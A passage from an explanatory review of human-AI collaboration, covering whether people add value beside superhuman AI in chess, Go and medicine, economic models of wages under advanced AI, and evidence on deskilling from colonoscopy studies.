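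This reply is plausible. Explanations and citations may disappoint so often because people can't learn which explanations to trust until they see which answers were right. But the positive estimate came from only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero or negative. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Berger and colleagues say researchers need to run that experiment.

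People can also get better at working with an AI without achieving synergy. Using detailed data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals about its performance. Someone who learns to accept everything a better AI suggests will do better than they would alone, but only as well as the AI. To beat it, they have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

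Feedback is also slower and messier outside the laboratory. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and for some patients may never find out. By the time someone has learned an AI's weak points, its developer may have released a version with different ones. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time also makes few mistakes to learn from. Feedback is therefore most likely to produce synergy in jobs where results arrive quickly and the AI makes a fair number of errors.

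### What can people add besides accuracy?

All these calculations assume that there is a right answer and that the AI has the information it needs to find it. Many decisions aren't like that. Autor and Manyika point out that there is no single best way to remodel a kitchen or care for a cancer patient. One patient may want to live as long as possible, while another would give up some months to avoid side effects. Even if an AI could predict the effects of both treatments perfectly, the patient would still need to choose.

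Margondai and colleagues distinguish this kind of judgement, deciding what to aim for, from the skill of checking whether an answer is correct. A better AI makes checking harder to do usefully, but someone still has to decide what they want. That person need not be an expert. For example, the patient's choice still matters even if the doctor has nothing to add.

People may also know things that the AI does not. The chest X-ray system could not use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on to interpret a scan. A nurse might know that a patient lives alone and will struggle with a complicated set of pills. The nurse's advantage lasts only until someone tells the AI. It will last longest where the knowledge is hard to put into words, or where people would share it with a nurse but not with a machine.

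The third contribution is taking responsibility. Patients and courts may want a person who can explain a decision, apologise for a mistake or lose their licence over it. That could keep people involved even when they don't improve the decision. But requiring a human signature does not guarantee useful oversight. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. Such rules can make a flawed system look safe and leave someone to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

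An employer can test how well its reviewers protect against AI errors. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the AI's answers and counting how many the reviewers catch. The employer should also count how many correct answers the reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

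## What happened after machines won at chess and Go?

Most experiments on collaboration last a single session, but chess players have lived for almost thirty years with machines that can beat the best of them, and Go players for ten. Detailed records of both games let researchers see how people's play changed.

The chess champion Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and won every game. He narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that matches between people and computers were interesting for only about ten years, because the machines "quickly went from too weak to too strong". By 2010, a $50 program on a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters, the players who hold the game's highest title.

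### Teams of people and computers

In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program during the games. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. With computers they tied 3–3. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, since neither player now had to worry about blunders.

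In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers. Kasparov reports that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. This pairing showed human-AI synergy, because people were still better than computers at strategy. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters and teams with more powerful machines. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good way of working could beat a strong player who also had a computer but used it less well.

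This was only one tournament, and nobody tested his explanation. The result also depended on programs that still made strategic mistakes.

### When did people stop adding anything?

Correspondence chess offers the best evidence. Players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, the programs that analyse positions. At the top level, a game is therefore a contest between two human-computer teams. The winners' margins have shrunk dramatically:

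| Event | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| 5th world championship, 1960s | 12 |
| North American Invitational, 1996 | 9 |
| 32nd world championship, won in 2022 | 2 |
| 33rd world championship, 2022 to 2025 | 1, shared by ten players |

Jon Edwards won the 1996 event and the 32nd world title. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of his wins in the world final came from a clerical error. According to a press article quoted on Slashdot, 119 of the final's 136 games were draws.

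The next final lasted almost three years, and 126 of its 136 games were draws. The other ten counted as wins only because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died. Tani (2025), in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, called the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". The ICCF wanted 17 players for the following final but could find only 15 who were qualified and willing.

Draws are only indirect evidence that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well, so a person might improve on an engine's moves without winning any more games. Draws have also become more common in games without engines. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The column attributes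 this to modern players making far fewer mistakes. A direct test would match human-engine teams against engines playing alone, with equal time. Even so, human help that almost never changes the result has little competitive value.

Players disagree about when this happened. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that contests between the best human and an engine stopped being meaningful after 2005, but that people still did valuable research on openings with their engines. ChessBase sells a database of correspondence games, so it has a reason to emphasize the human contribution. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, an anonymous player called braindied reports winning about a quarter of more than 500 ICCF games, but only two since 2017, one of them through a clerical error.

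Edwards puts the change a few years later, when engines based on neural networks became much stronger. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move that engines had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. He thinks people might still gain something by manoeuvring very slowly in blocked positions. He tried this in the 32nd final and spent 37 moves persuading his opponent to advance one pawn. He had to abandon the plan because the rest of it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw.

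Others are more hopeful. Berger writes in *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine* that positions where people can spot an engine's problem "have become rare, but they still exist". According to one answer in LessWrong's *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, players look for mistakes in published opening books and steer opponents into them.

These accounts are compatible if people still find occasional improvements but almost never one that wins a game. Human help clearly mattered in 2005, could still win games in 2017 and almost never did by 2025. Teams therefore remained useful for roughly 20 years after Kasparov's defeat, though by the end only a small group of specialists could still contribute.

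### What did Go players learn from AI?

AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says this came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later program that plays better than any person, to compare each move with the best one it could find. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

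Players also started leaving familiar sequences earlier. TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows* reports that 88 per cent of games in 2018 contained a combination of moves that nobody had played before, up from 63 per cent in 2015. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09.

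Memorising the AI's moves is unlikely to explain all of the players' improvement. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, even though by move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence not found in earlier records. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the AI's preferred moves. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes of the improvement.

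AlphaGo's games alone may not have taught people much. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. On average, a player's move gave a chance of winning about 3.5 percentage points lower than the AI's choice. This gap narrowed after October 2017, when programs such as Leela Zero became freely available. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, but with the new programs a player could try any move and see the AI's reply and the change in the chances of winning.

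The researchers concluded that people learn more when they can see an AI's reasoning. That is plausible, but the free programs also let every professional train at home against a superhuman opponent, and players had had 19 more months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

Some of the change also began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of a board by how strongly its unresolved fights depend on one another. When fights are closely linked, one move can affect several at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this complexity began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far weaker than professionals, and peaked in 2016 to 2019. The timing therefore does not fully support the paper's title. Players still make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate, so they have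 learned to enter complicated positions without fully mastering them.

Not everyone welcomed the way machines changed Go. Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in smatovic's TalkChess thread (2026), he said he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train with KataGo every day, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice of move more than 37 per cent of the time. That number alone is weak evidence of copying, because professionals in the data going back to 1950 matched KataGo about 40 per cent of the time. However, the two counts may cover different parts of the game.

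### Can people learn ideas that only a machine has found?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that led it to choose a particular plan, and kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. One such plan was to trade the queen for less valuable pieces and a better position.

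Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, these players, who are among the world's best, went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24 after the lesson, still missing more than half of the puzzles. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers. An answer also counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

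People can also keep using ideas from machines after the machines are gone. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem-solving experiment in which only one person in 600 found a counterintuitive strategy alone. When researchers put three AI agents into the first generation of players, the strategy spread and survived through four later all-human generations.

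### Did everyone start to play alike?

Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is how much one game differs from earlier games, from diversity, which is how much the games in a group differ from one another. If every professional adopted the same new opening tomorrow, their first games with it would be novel, but the games as a whole would become less diverse.

Studies of Go seem to disagree about AI's effect on human play partly because they examine different parts of the game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves after AI arrived. Openings were most diverse in the early 1980s, then became more alike as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, a process that began before AlphaGo. Beheim looked at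 the first moves of the game, while Shin and colleagues looked for new sequences anywhere in the first 60 moves, so AI could have changed later moves without displacing the most common openings.

The signs of convergence are stronger in chess. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent of the chess experts who responded said that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. All the respondents agreed that surprise still matters in games between people. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that openings on an online chess platform became less varied as its users gained experience with AI analysis.

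### Why do people still play each other?

After 1997 some people predicted that the public would lose interest in chess. Others replied that people still hold footraces although cars are faster. Kasparov thought this comparison missed something, because a chess program can make its user a better player, while a car doesn't help anyone run faster. Strong programs gave children a top-level opponent at home, even in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster lasted until 1991, and players then broke the record twenty times by 2010.

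People still compete against each other at chess. The 2025 World Cup began with 206 players, according to the international chess federation, FIDE (2025), and in late 2026 Chess Mail was following a world championship match between Javokhir Sindarov and Gukesh. FIDE called its 2025 senior championships "record-breaking", though one event is little evidence of whether chess as a whole is growing. Even correspondence chess still attracts players below the world final. Entries to the ICCF's norm tournaments, where players try to qualify for titles, rose by 6 per cent in 2024.

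Players train with engines, some played alongside them while that still helped, and most official over-the-board contests ban them. These bans need enforcement, and Shin, Kim and Kim showed that their measure could detect a known case of AI cheating between Go professionals, because the cheat's moves were suspiciously close to the AI's.

### How far does the comparison go?

Chess survived partly because spectators want to see the contest itself, so organisers can ban engines without making the event worse. A hospital that banned a better diagnostic system would harm its patients, who mostly want the right diagnosis. Books are closer to ordinary products than chess matches are, and AI has spread quickly in publishing. Youngblood and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of new releases in 2025 used AI assistance. Average quality fell, but there were so many more books that readers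 gained about 7 per cent more value overall.

The history of human-machine chess teams may be more relevant to other work than the survival of tournaments, because it shows that a partnership can be excellent and still be temporary. It is harder to infer from chess how long partnerships will last in other work. Chess has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner, which make it easier for a machine to take over the whole task. Human help might last longer in less clear-cut work, or disappear sooner because AI now improves so quickly.

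Research mathematics combines features of games and ordinary work. Alex Turner says AI is already superhuman in parts of it. Software can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. But they can't keep AI out as easily as chess organisers can, because an engineer who needs a theorem has no reason to care whether a human proved it.

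Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. They might learn as much from an AI-written proof as Go players learned from KataGo's analysis, or they might find it as hard to learn from as AlphaGo's unexplained moves. They also have to decide which questions are worth asking, a choice chess players never face because the rules define what counts as winning.

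## Would there be paid work beside AI that is better at everything?

Chess professionals can still earn a living because their audience wants to watch people play, but most workers' customers mainly care about the result. Some economists think there could be plenty of paid work even if AI becomes better at every job. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why a country can gain from trading with another that is better at making everything.

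### What does comparative advantage guarantee?

Suppose an AI system, using a robot where needed, can do 100 analyses or 10 care visits in an hour, while a person can do one analysis or one visit. In the time each visit takes, the AI could have done ten analyses, but the person could have done only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in visits.

Suppose a town needs five visits and as many analyses as it can get, and has one hour of AI time and one hour of the person's time.

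| Division of work | Visits | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the visits, person does an analysis | 5 | 51 |
| Person does one visit, AI does four | 5 | 60 |

The town gets nine more analyses by assigning one visit to the person. Dividing the work this way always produces a gain, however good the AI is, as long as its lead over the person is bigger in one job than in the other.

The price of AI time limits the person's pay. If anyone can buy AI time at $10 an hour, the AI's ten visits in that hour cost $1 each. Nobody would pay the person more than $1 for an equally good visit, and the person manages only one an hour, so the person can earn at most $1 an hour. If AI time falls to $1 an hour, that maximum falls to 10 cents. Visits are still the person's best option, because an analysis would earn a tenth as much.

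So the theorem implies that people would still have a role, but not that it would pay a living wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and still earn only a fraction of current wages. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that about a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet, though each has a comparative advantage in something.

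Low pay would matter less if AI also made everything cheap, but AI can't easily make more land. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), if people spend less in total on goods made by machines, they use the savings to bid for things that stay scarce, and rents rise. A family that saves $500 a month on automated goods could end up paying all of it in extra rent.

### What if computing power stays scarce?

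The $1 ceiling assumes that anyone can buy as much AI time as they want. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that people might keep well-paid work however good AI gets, because of comparative advantage. People have limited time and AI has limited computing power (Econlib, *AI and comparative advantage*), and computing power used for one job can't be used for another.

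Suppose AI time is scarce and each analysis sells for $50. An hour of analyses brings in $5,000, so the AI's owner would want at least $500 to have it do a visit instead. The person could charge almost $500 for the same visit, if the patient could afford it. In this case, AI's skill at analysis makes the person's time more valuable.

But such a high price gives companies a strong reason to build more computers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once there is enough of it, though they say this could take a long time. As companies added machines, the price of an hour of AI time would fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity, and the ceiling on the person's pay would fall with it.

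Chips may not keep getting cheaper quickly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

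Smith's argument therefore holds only if the valuable uses for AI continue to exceed what the available compute can support. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had said plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible, not certain.

### Are people like horses?

Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after engines became common. But most working horses no longer earned enough to cover their feed and stabling, so their owners stopped keeping them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that human wages could similarly fall below what people need to live on. He accepts that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but thinks AI that can replace people in every task could break that pattern.

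One commenter on *What about the horses* thinks the ease of copying AI makes it more like an engine than a rival worker. Raising and training a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. If a shortage of carers raised their pay, companies could run more copies of the AI long before any extra people had trained for the job.

A comment on *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a simple model of the race between tools that help people and machines that replace them. If the tools improve by 1 to 2 per cent a year and the machines by 10 per cent or more, human work eventually becomes obsolete. At rates of 1.5 and 10 per cent, a tenfold human lead would disappear in about 29 years.

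Unlike horses, which mostly pulled and carried things, people can learn new jobs. This helps a lot when machines take over some work, but much less when they are better at all of it. A more important difference is that people can own the machines. Even those whose work is worth very little can live on savings, shares, pensions or government payments. The horse comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about wages, but a poor guide to living standards. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly suggests that people may need income from something other than work.

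### What do economic models predict?

Wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls. If an economy grows from $100 to $300 and the share going to workers drops from 60 to 30 per cent, their total pay rises from $60 to $90. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI raises wages and lowers labour's share when it can replace workers fairly easily, but not too easily.

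In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that with enough compute AI could do any job, including physical and social ones, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He defines **bottleneck work**, such as producing energy or doing science, as work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Growth doesn't require more **supplementary work**, such as the arts or hospitality. In his model, AI ends up doing bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work stays entirely human.

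Even though people have a comparative advantage in care visits, there are too few people to do them all. As AI multiplied the number of analyses, the economy would run short of visits, so AI would have to do some too. AI's cost per visit would then set the price of every visit, as in the $1 example.

The wage in Restrepo's model is:

*wage* = *A* × *C*

Here *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, and *C* is the compute needed to replace the worker. For example, if replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 20 units of compute and each unit produces $2 of output, the nurse earns $40 an hour. If total compute then grows a thousandfold, the nurse still earns $40 in a much richer economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage employers would use AI instead.

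Computers could take decades to match the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one person. Eight billion people would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the world's present compute. If compute doubled every two years, it would take roughly 26 to 46 years to catch up. But AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that reasoning tasks need only 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second. It also argues that physical work may need so much more compute that people keep doing it, and keep a share of income, for a long time.

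Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they did not, a group of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this helps today's workers, because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. People now earn more partly because they are needed to run and complement machines, and they could lose that premium. The zone would also need land, energy and materials, and AI companies might outbid it for them. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources weaken his argument, but replies that AI would help to expand their supply, and that wages and rents together would still rise. That total could rise without benefiting people who own no land.

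Korinek and Suh ask how complex human tasks can get. If there are always some that AI cannot yet do, and enough of them, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to their complexity, AI eventually does everything, and wages collapse to what an equivalent machine would earn. They simulated four cases:

- **Business as usual.** AI takes over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks, and output and wages grow at about the pace of the past century.
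- **Full automation in 20 years.** Growth is far faster than in the first case, but wages collapse as the last tasks go.
- **Full automation in five years.** The same happens sooner, with growth up to about ten times as fast as business as usual.
- **A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks.** Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

Wages can fall well before AI can do everything if AI takes over tasks faster than companies can build the machines and buildings that make the remaining workers productive. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce, but that a breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's pay if companies have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms.

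### Could a few hard tasks keep wages high?

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks the tasks that are hardest for AI will hold back the whole economy. He calls the slowest parts of production "weak links". He points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which ones to invert. A hospital with instant diagnoses but no extra nurses could not treat many more patients.

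Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much richer a country would become if machines could do some of its work in unlimited quantities:

*new output ÷ old output* = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that this work accounts for, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Mental work that AI might take over is worth about a third of GDP. With their preferred *σ* of 0.3, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by less than 20 per cent. With *σ* at 0.5, output would rise by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. The estimate therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which is hard to measure.

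Labour's share of output depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can never do 5 per cent of tasks, the formula implies that output rises about 3.6-fold, and labour's share eventually approaches 100 per cent because only human work is still scarce. If machines can eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero.

| Model | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
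| Restrepo | Level off at the cost of replacing people with compute | Falls to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, endless hard tasks | Keep rising if there are enough such tasks | Can stay roughly steady |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Collapse | Falls towards zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks always human | Rise, then grow slowly | Rises towards 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | Limited by the cost of machines | Falls to zero |

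Weak links also mean that good automation can be better for workers than mediocre automation. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that AI could help workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. If an AI call centre is only 5 per cent cheaper than a human one, the staff lose their jobs and customers save little. If it is 99 per cent cheaper, customers have much more to spend on things that still need people.

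Critics think automation will come faster than Jones and Tonetti expect. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Their estimates of past automation are also shaky, because they got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". But even if they are right about the pace, weak links protect wages only while there are important tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

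### Where could lasting jobs come from?

People usually suggest three sources: tasks AI can't do, things customers want from a human, and roles the law reserves for people.

The evidence for the first is strongest in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several more decades, people will still help confused dementia patients through the night, rewire old buildings and run kindergarten classes. Companies have overestimated robots before. Autor and Manyika describe a General Motors "factory of the future" that opened in 1984, where robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and painted one another. GM closed it in 1992.

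Tasks that AI can't do yet are a poor basis for a lasting job. A robot that worked 16 hours a day for three years would work 17,520 hours. If it worked as fast as a person and cost less than about $127,000, including power and repairs, it would undercut the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Before robots become that cheap, people who had lost office jobs might retrain as electricians and carers, which would push down pay in those jobs.

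Restrepo suggests that some work might also survive because society may prefer to spend its compute on problems such as fusion energy or asteroid defence. Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". These jobs would not be well paid as a result, because the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker would still cap the wage.

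Demand for human-made things is a more promising source of paid work, because a better machine may not satisfy it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggles and achievements matter to spectators because the athletes are human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that the "relational sector" may stay scarce. As people get richer, they tend to spend more of their money on health care, entertainment and education, which often involve human contact.

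Even if people spent only a small share of their income on human work, wages could be high if the economy grew enough. Workers now receive about two thirds of GDP. If the economy grew tenfold and people spent 10 per cent of their income on human work, total pay would be 50 per cent higher than today. If they spent only 2 per cent, it would be 70 per cent lower. Nobody knows which share is more realistic, and most of the money might go to a few stars.

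Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human when the alternative is much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but not for sport, where spectators want to see humans compete. Many jobs fall between the two. A lonely patient may value a carer's company but prefer a machine to check the medicines. Sellers of human work also need to prove that a person did it, which is easier for a live concert than for a novel.

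Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to reserve for people, such as the work of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Official chess tournaments already have a similar rule that excludes computers. But a country needs only a limited number of judges, so supporting most workers this way would also mean reserving ordinary jobs that machines could do better. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation reduces output by a growing fraction. Voters might accept that loss to keep human judges, but they probably wouldn't accept bus fares ten times as high to keep human drivers.

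### What do employment figures show so far?

The clearest warning so far concerns young workers. Researchers used people's queries to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to judge whether AI mostly automates or mostly supports the work in each occupation. Employment of young workers fell where AI mostly automated the work, while employment grew where AI mostly supported it. Employment changed more than pay did. This fits the idea that companies hire fewer beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, though other differences between occupations could explain part of the pattern.

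In the workforce as a whole, Margondai and colleagues found little sign in labour-market data of the expected shift in human work from producing things to checking and directing AI. Individual companies have made larger changes. AI Frontiers reports that the payments company Block announced a cut from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000, and said it needed fewer people because of AI tools. But an employer's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a company may credit new technology to avoid admitting that it hired too many people.

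These figures are weak evidence about the long run. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that AI could hollow out some jobs, gradually reshape others and create new ones at the same time, so the total could hide big changes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises scepticism about even the best early findings, because the effects of past technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data.

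A deeper problem is that today's figures may not indicate what happens when AI is better at everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, early automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, and later automation lowers them by making workers less scarce, so wages could rise now and still collapse later. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's more gradual simulation, growth is nearly identical for about 75 years whether labour ends up with almost all income or almost none.

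A more useful measure would be the cost of having AI do an entire job, including checking its work and fixing its mistakes. If that cost fell well below the wage in one occupation after another, and people who lost those jobs could find only worse-paid ones, that would be a much stronger sign that people could no longer rely on comparative advantage to earn a living.

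## Does working with AI weaken people's own skills?

People can improve on an AI's work only if they have abilities it lacks or can catch some of its mistakes. Relying on AI might gradually weaken those abilities. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer had to fix more than 45 of its 100 errors to improve on it. If years of relying on the AI reduced the number she fixes from 50 to 40, the AI would make fewer errors alone than with her review.

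Experts could lose skills they already have, which researchers call **deskilling**. Beginners could fail to learn those skills. So far, the evidence of harm is stronger for beginners.

### Can a tool be part of someone's mind?

**Cognitive offloading** means using something outside the head to save mental effort, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Margondai and colleagues summarise research showing that offloading helps people with the immediate task but leaves them with less memory and skill for whatever they offloaded. One study linked habitual use of satnav to worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Some of this research is unreliable. A famous 2011 study claimed that people remember less when they expect they can look something up, but other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of it.

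Some philosophers doubt that offloading makes anyone less capable. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up later. They counted the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, finds it easy to use and trusts it without checking. On this **extended mind** view, testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing someone else with part of their brain switched off. Likewise, a programmer who always has an AI assistant might lose nothing important by forgetting how to code without it.

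AI fits the example badly because people shouldn't trust it automatically. Otto can rely on his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, but an AI can confidently state something false. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not using it as part of their mind. A user who trusted it as Otto trusts his notebook would stop catching its errors. So even if the extended mind view is right, people collaborating with AI still need their unaided skills to add something to its answers.

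### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in the job.

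There are other possible explanations for the fall:

- **The doctors were busier.** The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra work may have mattered more than the AI.
- **The patients were different.** Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained.
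- **The doctors may have looked less carefully.** Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long they spent examining the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find.

Doctors using the AI after its introduction found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent. Perhaps the AI did not fully make up for the skill they had lost, but busier doctors or healthier patients could have lowered both later figures.

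Critics also note that the study's other measures did not fall by a statistically significant amount. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as the main result, so the objection is weak for that measure. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because doctors found as many of these as before.

A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

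| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the first and last stages in either group. The results don't rule out a modest loss or gain, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

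The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less attentive whenever it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so they had time to get back into the habit of searching for themselves. If so, the Polish result shows a lapse of attention that doctors can recover from, though it could still harm patients examined while the AI is off.

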